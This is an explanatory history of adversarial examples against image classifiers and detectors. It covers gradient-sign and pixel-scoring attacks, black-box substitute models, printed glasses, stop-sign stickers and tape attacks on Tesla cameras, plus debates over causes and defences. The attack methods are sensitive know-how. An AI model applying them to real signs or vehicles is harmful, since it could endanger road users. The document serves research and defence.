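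√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

When two labels start with equal scores, a gap of 1.18 makes one of them about three times as probable as the other. Random changes would have to be 388 times as large as the aimed ones to have the same typical effect. That would be 776 brightness levels, in a picture that has only 256. This is why a faint, well-aimed change can alter a network's answer even when heavy random noise does not.

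Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build deep networks, though nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method was partly a test of this claim, because it treats the loss as linear around the image and takes one step. If the loss curved sharply, the step should often fail. The method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% on MNIST, and that of a deep network to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

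Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so a change designed to fool one should tend to fool the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a linear classifier gave the same wrong label to 84.6% of the adversarial digits that both misclassified. For the deep network and an RBF network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network also made many errors, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%. However, it generalised poorly, and the deeper versions the team tried were hard to train.

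They also tested two rival ideas. The first was that a model trained to represent the images themselves, and not just the boundaries between labels, would resist adversarial examples, but the one they tried had an error rate of 97.5% on adversarial digits. The second was that averaging several networks would cancel out their individual quirks, but an average of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1%.

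Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity did not explain every mistake or every case of transfer. Later results showed that adversarial training can make a network much harder to fool without changing its architecture, so its nearly linear parts can't be the whole cause of its vulnerability.

The fast gradient sign method made it practical to train on adversarial examples because it needs only one gradient per image. L-BFGS had to solve an optimisation problem for each image, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after attack. An enlarged network trained this way had an average test error of 0.782% on MNIST over five runs, which they noted was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method. Researchers later turned the same procedure into the main defence against attack,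 and Goodfellow later described the small-norm problem as a toy problem.

### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked how computer vision still differed from human vision, now that networks classified photographs almost as well as people. They evolved images without starting from a photograph. Their program changed images at random, measured the network's confidence in each label, and kept the image that had scored highest so far for each one.

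Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped to get recognisable pictures. For MNIST, they got static and abstract strokes that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, they tried two ways of generating images. When the program changed single pixels, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although the images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it changed a small formula that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these patterns make sense once a person knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons.

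Many patterns repeated one element, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that networks respond more to local details than to an object's overall structure. They suspected that the networks' confidence in these patterns came from the type of model. A classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, including enormous regions that contain no real photographs, and it can be very confident deep inside those regions.

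Retraining gave mixed results. The researchers added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, then evolved new images to fool the retrained network. On MNIST, they repeated this 15 times without any benefit. On AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn with the same kind of formula, to the new class. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the network learning to detect a style of drawing.

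Goodfellow and colleagues replied within weeks that breeding the images was unnecessary. They fed pure random noise to a digit network, and it gave some label more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of the samples. A linear classifier did so on 59.8% and the RBF network on none, as their explanation would predict. They thought the attractive patterns in the bred images came from the way the program drew them.

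Nguyen and colleagues' experiments include no attacker with a goal. Near the end of their paper, they discuss security, imagining someone defeating a face-recognition camera and mentioning driverless cars. We can infer little about why they began the work from this discussion or from the NASA fellowship that supported one of the three researchers.

### Testing people

If brains make the same mistakes, adversarial examples are weaker evidence of a defect in networks than Szegedy and colleagues had supposed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also saw practical implications. If people could resist such images, that would show resistance is possible, but if they couldn't, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure even when one component is easily fooled.

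Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so the experiment relied on transfer from networks to people. Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks that blurs the picture toward its edges, as the eye does, and then made changes that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which was enough to see but too little to change what a person with unlimited time would call the picture. Then 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

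Any added pattern makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also showed people control images with the same pattern added upside down. The upside-down pattern changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks held back for testing. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the controls. The difference between adversarial and control images was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

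In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which poor picture quality could not explain.

The experiment shows that some image changes that fool networks also bias human vision in the first fraction of a second. It does not show that people are fooled by the nearly invisible changes of 2013, which were many times smaller. The researchers also did not establish why extra time helps. The brain may correct the error through feedback between its areas, or people may have different weaknesses that attacks on these networks don't exploit.

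*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, cites a different overlap between people and machines. When people were asked which label a computer would give an adversarial image, they guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. This is weaker evidence of shared perception, because people can predict a machine's answer without being inclined to give it themselves.

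### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Early papers suggested that adversarial training might improve a classifier's overall performance. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that it can instead reduce accuracy on unaltered images, even with unlimited training data.

Their proof uses an artificial problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, any single weak feature predicts y hardly better than a coin toss. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

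Now let an attacker move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker shifts each weak feature against the label, the mean of the average becomes −0.03y, and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this problem escapes the choice. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

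δ × p/(1 − p).

With p at 0.95 this equals 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of no more than 19%.

Real photographs showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.93% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. With a budget of 2/255, ordinary accuracy fell only to 89.64%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it did not fall. When there were few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, the dataset behind the gains of both 2013 and 2014. The benefit shrank or reversed as the researchers added more images.

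*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related trade-off among 18 ImageNet networks. In its fitted curve, the L-infinity change needed to fool a network falls as the logarithm of its error rate falls, from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. One suggested reason is that a network must be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar dog breeds apart.

People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because they see well and small changes to an image don't mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks beat people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. This explanation is a conjecture, and their theorem covers only problems in which no strong feature predicts the label perfectly.

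Tsipras and colleagues also reported an unexpected benefit. When they coloured each pixel by its gradient, the images from ordinary networks looked like noise, while those from adversarially trained networks showed edges and other visible parts of the object. When they let attacks on the adversarially trained networks change pictures by very large amounts, the altered pictures often came to resemble the new class. These results gave people who wanted to understand networks a reason to study adversarial training even if they expected no attack, although Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments exploratory.

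### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The weak features in the artificial problem carry real information about the label, so a classifier that ignores them loses accuracy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs also contain such features. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its label, +1 or −1. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature. Each weak feature in the artificial problem is non-robust, because its average is 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it.

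Ilyas and colleagues tested the claim with a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For each picture, they chose a new label at random and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be stored under "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. If the small changes had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing from them about real cats.

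They also ran a harsher version, in which they relabelled every dog as, say, a cat, and every cat as some other fixed class. A network that learned from the visible shapes would get almost every image in the ordinary test wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the harsher one.

In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a new version of each training image. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new images kept the patterns that this network used and lost most of the others. A second network, trained on the new images in the ordinary way, was fairly robust. When the researchers made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network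 trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns. A test of five types of network supported this. The types that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

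### The published replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces an exchange about these results that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019.

Nakkiran (2019) challenged Ilyas and colleagues' account in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks. A network trained on these examples, mislabelled as in the earlier experiment, does not learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a particular classifier and carry no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this. They claim that non-robust features are enough to cause adversarial examples, and do not rule out other causes.

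Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes had added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. The harsher experiment limits this objection, because there the robust features mostly pointed to the wrong label. In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh examined the definition of such features. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that it unintentionally included features that combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one, but argued that these could not have produced their experimental results.

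Another reply was that the finding was a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations in their data and fail when those correlations change. On this view, researchers should study distribution shift in general, not only tiny worst-case changes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues limited their claim, noting that a pattern in the data can be useful and fragile without every model learning it. They maintained that the data are part of the cause, because they had made networks more robust by altering only the training images.

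### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Tsipras and colleagues had shown that adversarial training could lower accuracy, but some researchers still hoped to use adversarial examples to raise it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, thought the problem came from mixing clean and adversarial images in training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of images. Adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so a layer shared between the two kinds fits neither well.

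Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of these layers, a main set and an auxiliary set. Each training step uses the network with the auxiliary set to create adversarial versions of a batch of clean images. It then trains the shared weights on both versions, passing the clean images through the main set and the adversarial images through the auxiliary set. After training, the network needs only the main set to classify images.

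AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet. The gain was 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images, and 7.0 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. A still larger network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. These results supported the generalisation motive better than a few more correctly classified digits on MNIST. However, *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the method greatly increases the computation needed for training, and that its accuracy falls severely when it is limited to the computation used in ordinary training.

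### Explanations still in use

Researchers have not settled on one cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another candidate in its title. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in a layer. A small change to the image could then disturb many features slightly, and the disturbances could add up. The errors would come from how the network stores information, whereas Ilyas and colleagues trace them to real patterns in the data. Superposition would also fit the other half of Szegedy and colleagues' paper, since overlapping features would not line up with single units.

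The arithmetic of the linear argument is still correct, but it does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. The mislabelled pictures partly explain this, though Nakkiran's examples show that the explanation is incomplete.

The idea that robustness trades off against accuracy still has defenders, mostly in a more general form. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows with simple formal examples that a more accurate model can do worse on disturbed inputs. Suppose that there are two labels and that a disturbance reverses 60% of a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy then gets 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, of the disturbed inputs right. At 99% accuracy, the figure falls to 40.2%. The drop occurs because the model is badly chosen. One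 that kept most of its answers under disturbance would gain from higher accuracy.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label only under the conditions in which the data were collected. It recommends that models rely on the causes of a label, which still predict it when conditions change. Because the argument concerns changed conditions rather than an attacker who edits pixels, it is closer to the *Distill* reply about distribution shift than to the 2013 work on altered images that a network classified as ostriches.

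## Road signs, faces and cameras as tests of the safety argument, from 2015

Most researchers who asked why image networks make such strange mistakes had no attacker in mind, but security researchers soon asked who might want a network to fail. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) argued that the spread of deep learning was giving people a reason to attack it. Networks were starting to filter spam and forbidden pictures, and people already made money by getting past older filters. The paper also gave the example of a driverless car that uses a network to read traffic signs. If someone slightly altered a "STOP" sign so that the network misread it, the car would not stop.

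Their experiments did not involve cars or traffic signs. Over the next decade, other researchers tested the driving example in stages, with printed photographs, real signs, object detectors and finally cars on sale to the public.

### Goals, knowledge and a few bright pixels

Papernot and colleagues grouped attackers by their goals and knowledge. The goals include making the network less confident and building an input from scratch that receives a chosen label, as well as untargeted and targeted attacks on existing images. The attackers range from one who has the training data and the whole network to one who has only a collection of inputs and the network's outputs for them, and cannot try new inputs.

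Their own attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights. It changes a few pixels a lot, instead of every pixel a little. For each pixel, the program calculates how fast the score of the desired label rises as the pixel gets brighter (call this a) and how fast the scores of all the other labels rise in total (b). A pixel is useful if a is positive and b is negative, and its value to the attacker is then

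a × |b|.

Each pixel is scored by its effect on the target label, a, and its effect on the rival labels, b. A pixel with a = 0.3 and b = −0.2 scores 0.06, while one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 scores zero because it also helps the rival labels. The program alters the highest-scoring pixels until the label changes. On MNIST digits, it succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

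Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, a news article from July 2017, appears to have exaggerated the result. It reported that a Google paper had made AI perceive "a different object" 97% of the time by altering 4% of an image. This appears to be the same result, which came from Pennsylvania State University and its partners and concerned handwritten digits.

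### Attacking a model through a copy

An outsider rarely knows a network's weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) therefore studied an attacker who can only send images to a remote classifier and read the labels that come back. The attacker trains a substitute model on these labels and uses it for a transfer attack.

The difficulty is to choose the images. There are far too many possible images to try them all, and when the researchers sent random noise, the substitute learned nothing useful. Their solution starts with a small set of realistic images, for example ten of each digit. The attacker gets the target's labels for them, trains a first substitute, and makes one new image from each old one:

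new image = x + λ × sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the target's label).

The new image lies in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's label for it helps locate the boundary between classes. The attacker adds the new images to the set, gets their labels from the target, and trains the substitute again. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. A variant needs fewer queries because, in the later rounds, it makes new images from only a random selection of the existing ones.

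Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service returned a classifier that was 94.97% accurate, without revealing its design. One substitute, which started from 150 MNIST test images, was only 81.20% accurate, but 84.24% of the adversarial digits made with it fooled MetaMind's network. Another, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, and 78.72% of its adversarial digits worked. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier, as long as its boundaries are roughly where the target's are. The same attack fooled models hosted by Amazon with 96.19% of the adversarial examples and models hosted by Google with 88.94%.

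Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters needed thousands of queries for each message, whereas Papernot and colleagues made their queries once and could then alter as many images as they liked. Their attack also got past defences such as defensive distillation, because defending the target does not protect the attacker's substitute. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could each serve as substitutes for every type it studied except decision trees.

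The pixel changes in the MetaMind figures were as large as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255. The companies were real, but the researchers had set up the models in their own accounts.

A paper by Papernot and colleagues opens with a picture of a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign. They trained their own network on a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign, used substitute models to attack it, and fooled it with between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images. They wrote that an attacker might make "a car without failsafes" behave dangerously, but would have to change the image the car processes by altering the sign itself. They thought stickers or paint might do this.

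### From the printer to the camera

A camera adds blur, noise and changes of colour, any of which might destroy a carefully calculated pattern. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered ImageNet photographs to fool a network called Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them back to the network. They did not design the alterations to survive this process.

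They compared three attacks, using 102 randomly chosen images in each test. The first was the fast gradient sign method. The second, the basic iterative method, takes many small steps of the same kind. The third takes small steps towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane. The figures below are for changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

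| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints | Attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The last column gives what Kurakin and colleagues call the destruction rate. Among the images that the network got right when clean and wrong when altered, this is the share that it got right again after they were photographed. The attack that fooled the network most often with digital files was the least effective with photographs. Their explanation was that iterative attacks depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which a printer and a camera disturb. In a further test that supported this, they kept only images that had fooled the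 network with high confidence, and the destruction rate of the basic iterative method rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

They also showed printed pictures to a phone app running a different model, which misclassified a washing machine. But the photographer had pointed the phone straight at the page in normal indoor light. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that the prints seemed to work only in such limited settings. The result also depends on the equipment and set-up. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with an iPhone 13 Pro and found that printing destroyed the ordinary attacks, and the network classified the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the program calculated its loss from the network's outputs for the photographed prints.

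In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues considered a more specific attacker, someone who wants to get past a face-recognition system or pass for another person without looking suspicious. They printed colourful patterns and stuck them on spectacle frames. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, who changed every pixel slightly, they could change only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as they liked. To make one pattern work in many photographs, they minimised the average loss over a set of pictures of the wearer. They also favoured smooth patterns in colours that a printer can reproduce. When one male researcher wore a pair, the system identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures, although some other impersonations worked far less often.

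The spectacles had a plausible use, and the attacker controlled them. But the wearers faced the camera from a short distance, in light that hardly varied. An attacker who alters a road sign cannot rely on a frontal view, a short distance or steady light.

### The argument over distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's movement protects it from altered road signs. Its camera records a sign from many distances and angles, they reasoned, and an alteration that works in one view will fail in most of the others. A car that classifies the sign by majority vote over the video frames would therefore still stop at an altered stop sign.

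Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, an object detector, which, unlike a classifier, draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it. They altered photographs of stop signs by up to 51 brightness levels, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them again. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered printed signs and 29% of those altered with the basic iterative method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%. They concluded that the greater distance had made the attack ineffective.

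The data did not fully support this conclusion. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the clean signs, which left little room for the attack to reduce detection further. At half a metre the attack cut detection by more than half. When the researchers used the fast gradient sign method to alter signs to fool a separate classifier, the altered signs reduced detection more from further away. At 1.5 metres the detection rate was 7%, compared with 30% for clean signs. Lu and colleagues accepted that an alteration works best at some particular distance, but argued that it would fail at all others.

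They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ. During one approach, YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. Otherwise, the altered and unaltered prints gave similar results. They left open whether someone could build an example that worked from most viewpoints, and suggested that if nobody could, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

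The July paper drew quick replies. Goodfellow told Quartz that the altered signs clearly did interfere with the detector, and Nicolas Papernot said that a better attacker would design the pattern for different angles from the start. OpenAI did this within five days, in *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017). Athalye confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A network labelled one altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but the label went back to "tabby cat" when he enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002. He then produced a cat picture that kept the wrong label under random changes of scale, rotation, position and brightness. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the July paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was that "more research is needed".

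### Designing for every view at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method called expectation over transformation. It looks for an altered image x′ that gets the desired wrong label, on average, after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change in the light:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))].

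P is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, and d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation. The constant λ sets how heavily the program penalizes visible difference. At each step, the program draws a few transformations at random, calculates the gradient through each, and moves x′ in the average direction.

The logarithm favours changes that work moderately well in every view. Suppose there are only two views. A change that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.001 in the other has an average logarithm of −3.46. A change that gives it a probability of 0.6 in both views has a higher average, −0.51, so the program chooses that change.

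The method also applies to solid objects. The attacker controls the colours on the surface, and the transformation is the rendering of the object from some angle in some light. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the surface colours plus a constant, so the program can calculate how changing those colours affects the picture. Athalye and colleagues also included random colour errors, because the 3D printer reproduced colours badly.

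"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2017) tested whether altered images and objects would still fool a classifier when the view changed. Across 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label under an average of 96.4% of random transformations. In 200 tests on simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle, with "rifle" as the randomly chosen target label, and photographed it 100 times from different positions. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and recognised it in 10. It always recognised the unaltered versions of both objects.

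The turtle showed that a change of viewpoint is not always enough to defeat an attack, but it did not settle the question about cars. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, so its greatest distance was only 1.2 times its smallest, whereas a driver first sees a sign from many times the distance at which they pass it. The turtle was also the main object in each picture, and Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier whose weights they knew.

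### Stickers on a stop sign

Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, a separate group, tested real road signs over a wider range of distances. They first posted their paper in July 2017, and the later version is Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They chose signs because signs matter for safety, cameras capture them in varied conditions, and their plain design makes an alteration hard to hide. Another reason was that an attacker with no access to a car's computer can still reach a sign. Critics later asked why such an attacker would not simply knock the sign over.

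Like Athalye and colleagues, they looked for one alteration that works on average over many views, but they included real photographs of the sign from different positions as well as artificial changes. Their program minimises

λ × (size of the alteration) + (printing penalty) + (average loss over the photographs, with the desired wrong label as the answer).

The printing penalty, which the researchers took from the spectacles paper, is zero for colours that the printer can reproduce exactly. A mask confines the alteration to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker can't alter the background. To choose those parts, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, then ran it again with stickers where the changes had collected. They shaped some of the stickers to resemble graffiti, which people are used to ignoring.

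The researchers tested signs from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and then with a phone that filmed the signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed-limit label the researchers wanted. They built both classifiers themselves.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
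| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.67% | not tested |
| Black and white blocks | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | German signs, with US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures weaken the argument from majority voting. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer on more than four fifths of the frames, the majority vote will also be wrong. The graffiti stickers failed at five of the fifteen positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

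However, the researchers cropped every frame to the sign by hand before running the classifier. When they later used a partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the classifier for US signs and 60% on the other. Any wrong label would be a safety problem, and the stickers produced one 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

Even so, the experiment involved no self-driving car and no program that had to find the sign. This distinction soon disappeared from coverage of the experiment. In August 2017, *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, said that the stickers confused the "road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars".

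### Finding the sign first

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's own pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues objected that an attack on a road-sign classifier is of no interest in itself, because no application needs to classify neatly cropped pictures of signs.

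Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why detectors might be harder to fool. The sticker group's classifiers worked on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome. Cropping closely and then resizing also makes distant and near signs look much alike, which removes most of the variation that the attack was supposed to survive. A detector places its boxes inaccurately, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position and size each time. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings as evidence. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

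That remained true for about two months. In December, three of the four researchers built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though the alterations had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). The same month, the sticker group extended its method to detectors in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). According to Robohub's popular account of this work, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, YOLO missed a real stop sign with stickers on it in almost all the frames of a video, and the same patterns fooled Faster R-CNN. The group's full paper in 2018 gave lower figures for outdoor tests, with stickers hiding the sign from YOLO in 63.5% of frames.

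Also in December 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues at Google introduced the adversarial patch, a printed sticker designed to work in any scene, so the attacker needs no photograph of the scene beforehand. They designed it using expectation over transformation, averaging over many background pictures as well as the sticker's position, size and angle. In the best-known demonstration, a network identifies a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When someone puts the patch beside it, the network reports a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch is easy to see, but a person would take it for an odd sticker. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could share a patch over the internet for others to print, and warned that defences against small changes to an image may not help against large changes in a small area. Military researchers later tried patches on aircraft.

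### From a detector to a whole car

A detector is one part of a driving system. Other software follows each object from frame to frame, combines camera images with data from other sensors or maps, and decides whether to brake. An attack on the detector endangers people only if this software doesn't correct the error and the error lasts long enough to change what the car does.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects over time makes attacks harder, though carefully made examples still deceived the system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) ran complete driving software in simulation to test published methods for hiding stop signs. None of these attacks made the vehicle break a traffic rule. Their designers had not considered how large a sign appears at the distances where a car must start to brake. An attack that took this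 and the car's motion into account raised the rate of violations by about 70%, so the earlier attacks failed partly because of how they were designed.

Tests on cars sold to the public began to appear in 2019. Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security team, reverse-engineered the software of a Tesla Model S to study how its Autopilot system used the cameras. The car's wipers switched on when a neural network detected rain in the camera image, and the team triggered them by displaying an adversarial image on a screen. They also placed three small stickers on the road at an intersection. Autopilot misidentified the stickers as a lane marking and steered the car towards the lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can take over at any time.

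In 2020, the security company McAfee reported a simpler attack on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers began with calculated sticker patterns and simplified them until all they needed was a short strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The car read the sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate when the driver switched on cruise control. Newer Mobileye cameras did not make the mistake, and Mobileye answered that a person might have misread the sign too. If so, the attack is still a safety problem but a poor example of a difference between human and machine vision.

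Both teams chose a weakness in a particular product. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested how well attacks from the academic literature work on commercial traffic-sign recognition in general. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function in a particular car, but they seldom worked on other cars, and the overall success rates were much lower than the original papers had suggested.

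One likely cause was a design that the researchers call spatial memorisation, in which the system keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's location. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must therefore fool the detector in every frame. Suppose an attack succeeds in 95% of frames and the detector processes 20 frames of the sign. If the results were independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure could be higher, but the per-frame success rate clearly overstates the danger here. The same design helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection is enough.

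Researchers still use the driving example despite these complications. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of a decade of work, opens with the "huge risk" that adversarial examples pose to automated driving. Yet the people who carried out these attacks were researchers, and there seems to be no well-documented case of anyone using an adversarial sign or sticker to cause harm on a public road. Cars also misread signs when there is no attacker. In 2017, Quartz mentioned a Carnegie Mellon University professor whose Tesla had mistaken a highway junction sign for a speed limit of 105 miles per hour.

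## Defences, the attacks that broke them, and the rules for testing

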